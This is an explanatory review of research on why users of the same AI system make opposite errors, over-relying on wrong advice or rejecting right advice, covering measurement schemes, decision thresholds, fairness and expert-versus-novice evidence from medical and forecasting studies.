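# Over-trust and distrust of the same AI systems within one population

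## What does it mean to trust an AI system too much or too little?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's belief that an AI system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Because AI systems make mistakes, users have to keep deciding whether to accept the advice they get. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. Users of the same system make both errors, which creates a problem for designers and regulators. A warning that makes everyone more sceptical may help people who accept too much advice but harm those who already accept too little.

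In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues had 46 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly laypeople in medicine, diagnose fictitious patients with an AI screening tool. For each patient, participants read a list of symptoms, chose between common cold, influenza and dengue fever, then saw the tool's diagnosis and could change their answer. Two participants could see the same advice in this task and make opposite mistakes. Suppose both choose influenza for a patient who has a cold. The tool correctly displays "common cold", but one participant ignores it and keeps influenza. For a second patient, who has influenza, both choose correctly. The tool then wrongly displays "dengue", and the other participant follows it and switches to dengue.

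The two patients are an illustration, but the data included both types of participant. The researchers chose 60 of the tool's diagnoses, 30 right and 30 wrong. Seven participants accepted less than a third of the right advice that contradicted them, and eleven rejected less than a third of the wrong advice that contradicted them. Another 20 did better on both counts. The published groups cover 38 of the 46 participants. The proportions would probably be different with a tool that was wrong less than half the time.

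### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" and "reliance" are close to synonyms, but researchers distinguish them, mostly following *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review from the University of Iowa. In it, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. As Lee and See put it, "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance." Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, but the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

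People also sometimes rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option available. The same customer could trust an adviser in general but turn down one recommendation. People also have reasons to rely on AI that have little to do with trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and curiosity about what the system can do.

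People's reported trust in an AI system can be higher or lower than their behaviour would suggest. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people said they trusted a system but did not use it, perhaps because the technology made them anxious or the stakes seemed high. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported willingness to rely on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between participants. The figure for use of the AI's explanations was about 7%. Trust questionnaires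 therefore predict behaviour, but only loosely, and a survey in which most people say they distrust AI is poor evidence that most people reject its advice.

Some philosophers object to saying that people trust AI. They argue that trust is a response to another's good will or sense of obligation, and since a machine has neither, people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues concede that this may be right about machines but reply that it doesn't change the psychology, because people do treat AI as something they can trust. In one experiment, participants found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say and "I trust the moon" an odd one. The objection matters little here, because a belief about whether a system will help can be mistaken whether or not the system has a will.

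### Four outcomes and three rates

To find out whether reliance has gone wrong, a researcher needs to know what the person would have answered alone. Schemmer and colleagues borrow a procedure from older research on human advisers: the person answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Suppose the advice contradicts the first answer. If the advice is right, the person can accept it and correct a mistake, or reject it and keep the mistake. If the advice is wrong, the person can accept it and spoil a correct answer, or reject it and keep the correct answer. Counting these four outcomes over many cases gives three rates:

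Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ (right advice accepted + right advice rejected)

Over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ (wrong advice accepted + wrong advice rejected)

Switch rate = all contradicting advice accepted ÷ all contradicting advice received

Schemmer and colleagues define "relative AI reliance" as one minus the under-reliance rate and "relative self-reliance" as one minus the over-reliance rate, so a perfect user scores 1 on both. The switch rate is simpler than the over-reliance and under-reliance rates but more misleading, as an invented example shows. Three people each receive 20 pieces of advice that contradict their first answer, and ten of the 20 are right.

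| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 80% | 10% | 15% |
| Person B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Person C | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Person C is good at telling right AI advice from wrong. A and B have almost no such ability, since A rejects nearly all advice and B accepts nearly all of it. Yet the average switch rate of A and B is 50%, the same as C's. If a study reported only the mean switch rate, readers could not distinguish a population of careful users from an even mix of stubborn and credulous ones.

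Averaging each error rate across participants also hides the mixture of people who over-rely and people who under-rely. In the screening experiment, 18 of the 46 participants leaned heavily towards one error or the other, and the standard deviations were about a third of the scale. The mean rates, 42% for over-reliance and 45% for under-reliance, suggest instead a typical user who errs moderately in both directions.

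All three rates exclude cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start. If a participant chooses influenza, sees that the tool also displays influenza, and confirms her answer, she may have relied on the tool or ignored it, and the record is the same either way. In the rare case where someone abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, it is hard to call that reliance on anything. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason for recording the first answer, which is that it matters whether the AI led a person to abandon a correct judgement or the person would have been wrong anyway. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning once they agree with its conclusion, an effect the rates cannot measure.

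Not all researchers measure over-reliance this way. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, ten used an older one, and two measured whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. The older scheme compares only the AI's advice with the final answer, so it counts people as over-reliant even if they had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them.

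The denominators also differ. Raees and Papangelis give formulas that divide each type of error by all initial disagreements between the person and the system, whichever was right. By that definition, a person who accepts 80% of wrong advice scores 40% when half of the contradicting advice is wrong and 8% when a tenth of it is, so the score can change with the system even if the person's behavior doesn't. The rates given above are better for comparing users with each other, and two published "over-reliance rates" are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

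The scheme has gaps. It doesn't cover cases where the person and the system disagree and are both wrong, which can happen when there are three diseases to choose from. It needs a correct answer to score against, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the output of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. It also requires people to give their own answer before they see the advice, which they seldom do when they ask a chatbot a question.

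### Where the ideas came from

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse meant neglecting automation or using it too little, and they traced it largely to false alarms. If a fault occurs once in a thousand checks and the alarm misfires in 1% of the others, about ten false alarms sound for every real one, and operators learn to ignore the alarm. This happens when designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Abuse meant that designers and managers automated a job without thinking about the people left to do the rest of it, which could push those people into misuse or disuse. Parasuraman and Riley also warned that "large individual differences" made it hard to predict who would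 use automation at all.

Seven years later, Lee and See attributed misuse and disuse to a mismatch between trust and what the machine can do. They describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. At the other extreme, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is for the task and the person at hand. On a graph of trust plotted against capability, it lies along the diagonal, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. Besides the right average level of trust, Lee and See call for resolution, meaning that trust rises and falls with real differences in capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments. A driver's trust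 lacks specificity if she trusts a navigation device equally in a mapped city and on an unmapped track, even if her overall level of trust is sensible.

Calibration describes a level of trust, while over-reliance describes single acts, so well-calibrated trust does not rule out over-reliance. Someone with well-calibrated trust in a system that is right nine times out of ten will still accept some wrong advice if the errors are not visible. Whether that is a fault depends partly on how well they would do alone. A trusting temperament does not necessarily lead to misuse either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

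Researchers then studied the two errors separately. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, credits the concept to Mosier, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the evidence from aviation and the monitoring of machinery to AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The four outcomes above don't cover these overlooked problems, because the user has no advice to accept or reject. The bias is well documented, but its causes are less settled. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that people under time pressure relied on automation more in some experiments and less in others.

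Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice despite evidence that it is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, in a paper on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore named algorithm appreciation, people's tendency to give advice more weight when they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference is not necessarily a mistake, since the algorithm may well deserve the extra weight.

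Both literatures made claims about people in general. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, still describes one as showing that users defer too much to algorithms and the other as showing "the opposite pattern", in which users abandon algorithms after minor mistakes. These findings seem contradictory as claims about users in general, but they could equally reflect differences between users, or between systems and tasks. An experiment that counts only one kind of error can't show which explanation is right. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure named over-reliance and 8 one named under-reliance.

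Newer studies count both over-trust and distrust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, coding each acceptance of wrong advice as automation bias and each rejection of right advice as algorithm aversion. Rejecting right advice was the more common error in both samples, by 718 to 143 in one and 229 to 20 in the other. These counts depend on how many chances participants had to make each error. The labels are also too broad, since a participant may reject a recommendation because of doubts about the case rather than an aversion to algorithms.

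### One word for several things

The 2026 reviews agree that trust and reliance are separate quantities. Raees and Papangelis also distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance. How often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer shows that they used the advice, but determining whether they should have requires a comparison with the correct answer. Everett and colleagues distinguish trusting a system to perform well from trusting it to be honest and do no harm. A person can have a high level of one kind of trust without the other, but many questionnaires combine the two in a single score.

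Everett and colleagues conclude more broadly that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the situation. In a survey of 48,340 people around the world, respondents were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI or AI in personnel management. The same person can also trust the same technology more in one situation than in another. For example, people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves. Outgoing, open and agreeable people also tend to report more trust. Everett and colleagues recommend that developers plan for "diverse trust responses rather than a single user profile".

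A person's profile can also change from one version of a tool to another. The 46 participants in the screening experiment also used a second version of the tool, which von Felten and colleagues had trained on data with far too many dengue cases. Like the first version, it got 30 of 60 diagnoses right. But the number of participants who mostly kept their own answers rose from 7 to 39, and the number who mostly followed the tool fell from 11 to zero.

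## When do different levels of trust count as errors in opposite directions?

Two people can accept very different shares of the same AI advice without either being wrong. One may know the subject better, or have more to lose from a mistake. To call one over-reliant and the other under-reliant, a researcher needs to know how much advice each should have accepted. That depends on how well the person can tell right advice from wrong, and on how harmful it would be to accept wrong advice or reject right advice.

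### The same average from very different users

In a task with only two options, such as judging whether the price of a used car is reasonable or too high, either the person or the AI must be right whenever they disagree. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements. User A accepts its advice every time, while User B accepts it in 40 cases chosen at random. On average they accept 70% of the advice, which matches the share that is right, so as a pair they look well calibrated.

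A and B both do poorly. A makes 30 errors, all of them over-reliance. B accepts about 12 pieces of wrong advice and rejects about 42 pieces of right advice, for a total of about 54 errors, most of them under-reliance.

Telling both users to move towards accepting 70% would help B but harm A. A user who accepts 70 pieces at random accepts 21 wrong ones and rejects 21 right ones, making 42 errors, 12 more than A. Psychologists call this habit probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, a study of people and other primates, gives the example of two buttons, one of which pays out on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while dividing presses 70 to 30 wins only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

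The same arithmetic works for any AI system. If it is right in a share q of disagreements, and a user accepts a share r of its advice at random, then

Share of disagreements that end in error = q − r(2q − 1)

When q is above one half, each extra acceptance reduces the expected number of errors, so a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong does best to accept all of it, and to reject all of it when q is below one half. An acceptance rate alone therefore never proves miscalibration. A's rate of 100% may be the best that A can do, even though it looks gullible.

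An acceptance rate that matches the AI's accuracy doesn't show that someone accepted the right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same acceptance rate can produce many levels of decision accuracy, and that the range is widest when the rate equals the AI's accuracy. If 70 of an AI's 100 pieces of advice are right, someone who accepts 70 may have picked exactly those and made no errors, or may have accepted all 30 wrong ones and rejected 30 right ones, making 60 errors. Someone who accepts 90 makes between 20 and 40 errors.

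Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern among 240 people who judged used-car prices with AI help. The AI was right about 75% of the listings and participants followed it 69.5% of the time, which looks like good calibration. But only about 64% of their final answers were right, and they would have scored 75% by following the AI every time. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Had they overridden the same amount of advice at random, they would have scored about 60%. Their own judgement gained them four points over chance and lost them eleven compared with blind acceptance. (Participants gave only one answer, after seeing the advice, so these figures include cases where they would have agreed with the AI anyway.)

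Accuracy can improve while over-reliance gets worse. Participants who saw the most detailed version of the advice got 66.9% of answers right, compared with 61.8% for those who saw the plainest version. But they rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, while the plainest-version group rejected 43.8%. They did better overall because they accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice, and most of the advice was right.

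### The best rate depends on the user

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. A strong team under-relied on the AI, a weak team over-relied on it, and middling teams had the best balance. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These overall figures don't show how the teams differed. A weak team has good reason to accept more advice than a strong one, so some of the difference in reliance may have been sensible.

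Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. A user who is right 60% of the time when working alone will disagree with it in 44 of 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 32 of those, or 73%. A user who is right 90% of the time will disagree with it in 26 cases, and the AI will be right in only 8, or 31%. If neither user can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the weaker user should accept all of them and the stronger user none, so two users can have the largest possible difference in acceptance rates without either making a mistake.

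This also means that a mistaken belief about the AI may do no harm. In a model of lie detection in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a person switches to the AI's answer if they think it is more accurate than they are. Learning the AI's true accuracy changes what they do only if they were wrong about which of them is more accurate. The user who is right 60% of the time trusts the AI too much if she believes it is right 95% of the time and it is actually right 80% of the time, but she would accept its advice in either case.

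Most users can spot at least some wrong advice, but that doesn't always make it worthwhile to reject advice they doubt. Take three more users who face the original 100 disagreements, in which the AI is right 70 times:

| | Wrong advice doubted | Right advice doubted | Errors if they accept everything | Errors if they reject what they doubt | Better acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User C | 12 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 30 | 32 | 100% |
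| User D | 18 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 30 | 19 | 75% |
| User E | 27 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 30 | 10 | 66% |

User C has some ability to detect errors, since she doubts 40% of the wrong advice and only 20% of the right advice. She would still do better to ignore her doubts, because right advice is so much more common that 14 of the 26 pieces she doubts are right. With this AI, acting on doubts helps only if a user's rate of doubt is more than 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, times as high for wrong advice as for right advice. In the used-car experiment, where the ratio had to exceed 3, participants overrode wrong advice only 1.4 times as often as right advice.

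Signal detection theory gives a standard way to separate this ability from a general readiness to accept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, applies it to the checking of AI-assisted work. If H is the share of wrong items a person rejects and F the share of right items they reject, their sensitivity is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

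where Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. B rejects 60% of both kinds of advice and scores zero. C scores about 0.6, D about 1.5 and E about 2.6.

People in real experiments seem closer to C than to E. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which probably understates how well individuals can tell right AI answers from wrong ones, because pooling people with different levels of caution lowers the score. Even so, the pooled figures imply that people ended up with the wrong answer in about 48%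 of disagreements, and that always accepting the AI's answer would have cut that to 38%.

Hard cases do not fully explain why people rejected so much correct advice. Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. This person would have sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, about twice as often as people who had already committed to the opposite answer. But the second person would also have rejected the AI's wrong answers less often, 47% of the time.

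*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the best rate as how often a rational decision-maker would accept contradicting advice. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. People over-rely if they accept contradicting advice more often than this decision-maker would, and under-rely if they accept it less often.

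By this definition, whether A and B err in opposite directions depends on the cases. If the cases contain enough information to identify all the wrong advice, the rational rate is 70%, so A over-relies and B under-relies. If they contain nothing that distinguishes right advice from wrong, the rational rate is 100%, so B still under-relies but A does not err.

Guo and colleagues divide a person's losses into those from accepting too much or too little advice and those from accepting the wrong pieces of advice, which they call discrimination loss. They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. Participants accepted more advice than the benchmark, but nearly all their losses came from accepting the wrong pieces.

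Counting errors by type can lead researchers to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose 30 of 100 pieces of advice are wrong, and a user accepts 90 of the 100 at random. She makes about 34 errors, about 27 of them from over-reliance. A researcher might conclude that she needs to be more sceptical, but unless she also gets better at telling right advice from wrong, she would make fewer errors by accepting all 100.

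### When one mistake costs more than the other

All of this treats every error as equally bad. Let p be the chance that a piece of advice is right, Ca the cost of accepting wrong advice and Cr the cost of rejecting right advice. Accepting then costs (1 − p)Ca on average, and rejecting costs pCr. Accepting is the better choice when (1 − p)Ca is less than pCr, which rearranges to

p > Ca ÷ (Ca + Cr)

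If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, the user should accept any advice that is more likely right than wrong. If it is nine times as bad, the user should accept advice only when the chance that it is right exceeds 90%.

The verdict on A and B can change when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose that accepting wrong advice does 3 units of harm and rejecting right advice does 1. Users should then accept the AI's advice only if it is right more than 75% of the time, and it is right only 70% of the time. A's 30 errors do 90 units of harm and B's 54 errors do 78, while a user who rejected everything would make 70 errors and do 70 units of harm. B, who seemed far too sceptical when both errors were equally harmful, now accepts too much.

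*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes" and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. People seem to adjust their criterion to the stakes to some extent. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely less when a mistake would hurt them, such as sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

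The right threshold for accepting advice can also vary with what the AI recommends, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a health worker is deciding whether to refer a patient to hospital, and a missed referral does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary one. If the AI recommends a referral, she should accept unless the chance that it is right is below 10%. If it recommends against one, she should accept only if that chance is above 90%. Following these rules will lead her to reject some right advice and accept some wrong advice, and a study that ignores the difference in harm will count both as errors.

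### Which error does more harm?

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, argue that over-reliance is the more serious error, at least in healthcare. They showed mock chatbot answers to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, and asked whether the workers would follow them. Half the answers were wrong. On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers said they would follow 84.7% of the right answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones.

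They argue that a worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her colleagues, so the patient gets the usual care and the chatbot has merely failed to help. A worker who follows a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. They add that over-reliance starts with an AI failure that the user doesn't notice, whereas under-reliance reflects how the user sees her own expertise.

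The argument about consequences works for the wrong dose, but not for all of the study's scenarios. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility and her family objects. The right advice is to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice is to stop. A worker who rejects the right advice and a worker who follows the wrong advice may both stop counselling, which would leave the mother in the same position. Workers who reject the advice may also have little to fall back on. Wadhwa and colleagues note that these workers often have limited training and wait a long time for expert advice, and that a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, can threaten a life.

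In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin argue that under-reliance can be just as harmful as over-reliance. Their example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this, relied on their own mistaken judgement and fired. The case is a counterexample to the idea that rejecting a system's advice is the cautious choice, but it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

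Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin also suggest why over-reliance gets more attention. AI errors now tend to look plausible, so people worry about missing them. Psychologists have also repeatedly found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. If that is why, the amount of attention each error gets is a poor measure of the harm it does.

The total harm from each kind of error depends on how often it happens and how much harm it does each time. How often it happens changes with the AI's accuracy. Wadhwa and colleagues tested chatbots that were wrong half the time. At the rates they measured for routine questions, 100 answers would lead to about 29 cases of following wrong advice and 8 of rejecting right advice. If workers kept the same habits with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the numbers would be about 6 and 14, respectively.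 Over-reliance would then do more total harm only if each case were more than twice as bad as a case of rejecting right advice. Experiments that make the AI wrong unusually often, to get enough errors to study, will therefore tend to exaggerate the importance of over-reliance.

Over-reliance is the greater danger when the AI is often wrong, the advice is to do something risky and the user has a good alternative. Under-reliance becomes the greater danger as systems improve, or where the alternative is poor. Choosing which error to guard against matters less if a design can reduce one without increasing the other. When the mock chatbot spoke in the voice of the state health department, workers followed 90.5% of its right answers to routine questions and only 9.1% of its wrong ones, although those two figures are based on only about 30 judgements.

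### Is distrust always an error?

Some people's distrust may not be an error, because the AI may be less accurate for them than for others. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for the British public sector, explains that the data used to train and test a model can encode past inequality, which then affects the model's conclusions.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 disagreements concern members of a minority. The AI is right in only 8 of those 20 but in 62 of the other 80, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A woman from the minority who rejects everything it says about people like her makes 8 errors in the 20 cases, and would make 12 if she accepted it all. A researcher who compared her trust with the AI's overall accuracy would wrongly class her as under-reliant, because the AI is wrong in most of the cases she rejects.

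Leslie and colleagues describe how a seemingly neutral rule can put one group at a disadvantage, which lawyers treat as indirect discrimination. Telling everyone to base their trust in a system on its average accuracy could be such a rule.

But lower accuracy justifies rejection only if it falls below the threshold. If the AI were right in 12 of the 20 cases, it would still be less accurate for the minority. Yet if wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting advice were equally harmful, a user who couldn't tell right advice from wrong should accept it. A fair suspicion about one kind of case doesn't justify rejecting advice about the others. The workbook also lists "automation-distrust bias" next to over-reliance among the fairness problems that can arise when an organisation uses a system.

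Other people refuse to use AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. They may think it undignified for a machine to judge a person, object to handing over their data, or distrust the company or government that owns the system. Leslie and colleagues base fairness on the equal respect owed to every person. Someone who feels that an automated judgement denies them that respect will not change their mind on learning that the system is right 95% of the time.

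The threshold can include such objections. Let K be what it costs a person to use the system at all, whether or not its advice is right. Using it is then worthwhile only when

p > (Ca + K) ÷ (Ca + Cr)

Once K is as large as Cr, the threshold reaches 100% and no level of accuracy is enough. Some people would say that dignity can't be weighed against other considerations in this way, but the same conclusion holds for them.

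Refusing to use a system is different from rejecting advice that is already on the screen. Privacy can be a reason to refuse the system, but not to ignore its advice once the person has handed over the data. The same person can also accept a system's advice but avoid using the system. Wadhwa and colleagues found that the health workers liked the health department's chatbot least, although they judged its advice best. One said that it felt "like it was checking me instead of helping me". She might use its advice well in an experiment and still prefer never to open it.

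A principled refusal can also be mistaken, for instance if it rests on a false belief about who will see the data. It is harder to defend when it puts someone else at risk, so a doctor has less justification for ignoring an AI diagnosis on principle than a patient has for declining one.

### What a study has to measure

To show that people err in opposite directions, a study has to test each person many times, with both right and wrong advice that contradicts their first answer. In the used-car experiment, each participant judged 16 listings, and the AI was wrong about four of them on average. If all 240 participants had the same 50% chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, and each saw four pieces, about 15 people would accept all four by luck and another 15 would reject all four. A researcher could mistake these people for believers and sceptics, even though everyone was alike. The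 differences between people therefore have to be larger than chance would produce, and ideally the same people should lean the same way in a second session.

For each person, a study should report how often they accepted wrong advice, how often they rejected correct advice, how accurate they were when working alone, and how often the AI was right when the two disagreed. A researcher can then work out how the person would have done by accepting everything or rejecting everything. The population contains opposite errors if some people could have done better by accepting more advice and others by accepting less, given what each could notice. The study should also report sensitivity separately, because accepting the wrong advice is a different problem from accepting too much.

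"Better" also needs a definition that the participants share. An experimenter can base their pay on a stated penalty for each kind of mistake, so that a cautious participant isn't simply weighing the mistakes differently. Where the AI's accuracy may vary between groups, each group needs its own benchmark. Participants should also be free to decline the advice before seeing it and to explain why, because otherwise an objection to the system will count as a mistake about the case.

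## Do experts under-use AI advice while novices over-use it?

A common explanation for why some people trust an AI system too much and others too little is that they differ in expertise. Experts supposedly trust their own judgement too much and reject correct advice, while novices accept wrong advice because they can't spot it. Expertise here means skill and experience in the task, such as reading X-rays, rather than knowledge of how AI works.

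The explanation that experts under-use AI advice while novices over-use it makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. Experts often accept less advice than novices, but this alone doesn't show that they under-use it, since people who do well on their own should accept less. To support both claims, a study has to find that experts are more likely than novices to reject correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes, and that novices are more likely than experts to follow wrong advice.

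The evidence that novices over-use AI advice is fairly good, at least in medicine. The evidence that experts under-use it is weaker than it first appears, mostly because novices also reject a lot of correct advice.

### Forecasters who ignored advice

The idea that experts resist algorithms goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl described how sceptical experts were that a simple formula could outperform them. For decades the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested it by measuring how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

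Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150, sees advice of 160 and settles on 155 gives the advice a weight of 50%. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Participants who thought the estimate came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45%, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people.

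Another experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether certain governments would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and whether the United Kingdom would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public relied more on advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals relied little on any advice, and they forecast less accurately than the public when the advice carried that label.

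The professionals ignored human advice too, so this classic evidence that experts under-use algorithms doesn't show a particular aversion to machines. The two groups also differed in other ways. For example, all but three of the professionals were men, and they were older on average. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, so it depends heavily on which events happened to occur. On one question, the advice was that sanctions had a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline, so ignoring the advice would have helped.

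The public under-used algorithms as well. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people. They argue that participants should have adopted this average completely, because one person's guess adds almost nothing to it. Participants gave it a mean weight of 34%.

### Doctors and wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients with the help of written advice, which was wrong for two of the patients. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI.

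Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other doctors showed no significant difference. Yet the label had no significant effect on either group's accuracy. The radiologists didn't act on their stated dislike of AI advice, which is another reason not to treat opinions about AI as evidence of how much people rely on it.

The less specialised doctors made more mistakes than radiologists whether the advice was right or wrong. The published results imply that they misdiagnosed about 62% of cases with wrong advice, compared with about 50% for radiologists, and about 25% of cases with right advice, compared with about 10% for radiologists. The doctors saw the advice before giving a diagnosis, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes they would have made alone.

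Experience made a bigger difference in mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts for cancer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied how 27 inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists responded to an AI's suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The figures given here come from the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). The AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

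When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the other group to get the rating right. But they still got more than half of those cases wrong, so they do not appear to have ignored the AI. When the suggestion was correct, the two groups did about equally well.

In some studies, computer advice harmed skilled readers of medical scans more than less skilled ones. Roy and colleagues cite work by Povyakalo and colleagues on older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the detection rate by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at distinguishing cancers from harmless findings, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. A radiology news report, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, describes an experiment in which radiologists'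 median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. The radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, which may help explain how the AI misled them.

### The Barrett's oesophagus study

The most direct evidence that experts misuse correct advice comes from *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025). The paper analyses a trial in which 22 doctors looked for early cancer, with and without AI, in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become cancerous. Four of the doctors were experts in the condition.

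Roser and colleagues report that when the AI was right, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one, while non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong answer (p = 0.042 for both). They suggest algorithm aversion as a possible reason for the experts' behaviour.

The first finding rests on 11 changes for the worse. When the AI was right, experts changed 21 answers, five for the worse, and non-experts changed 76, six for the worse. Comparing those two proportions gives the published p-value. The second finding seems to be the same comparison in reverse, because all the other changes were for the better.

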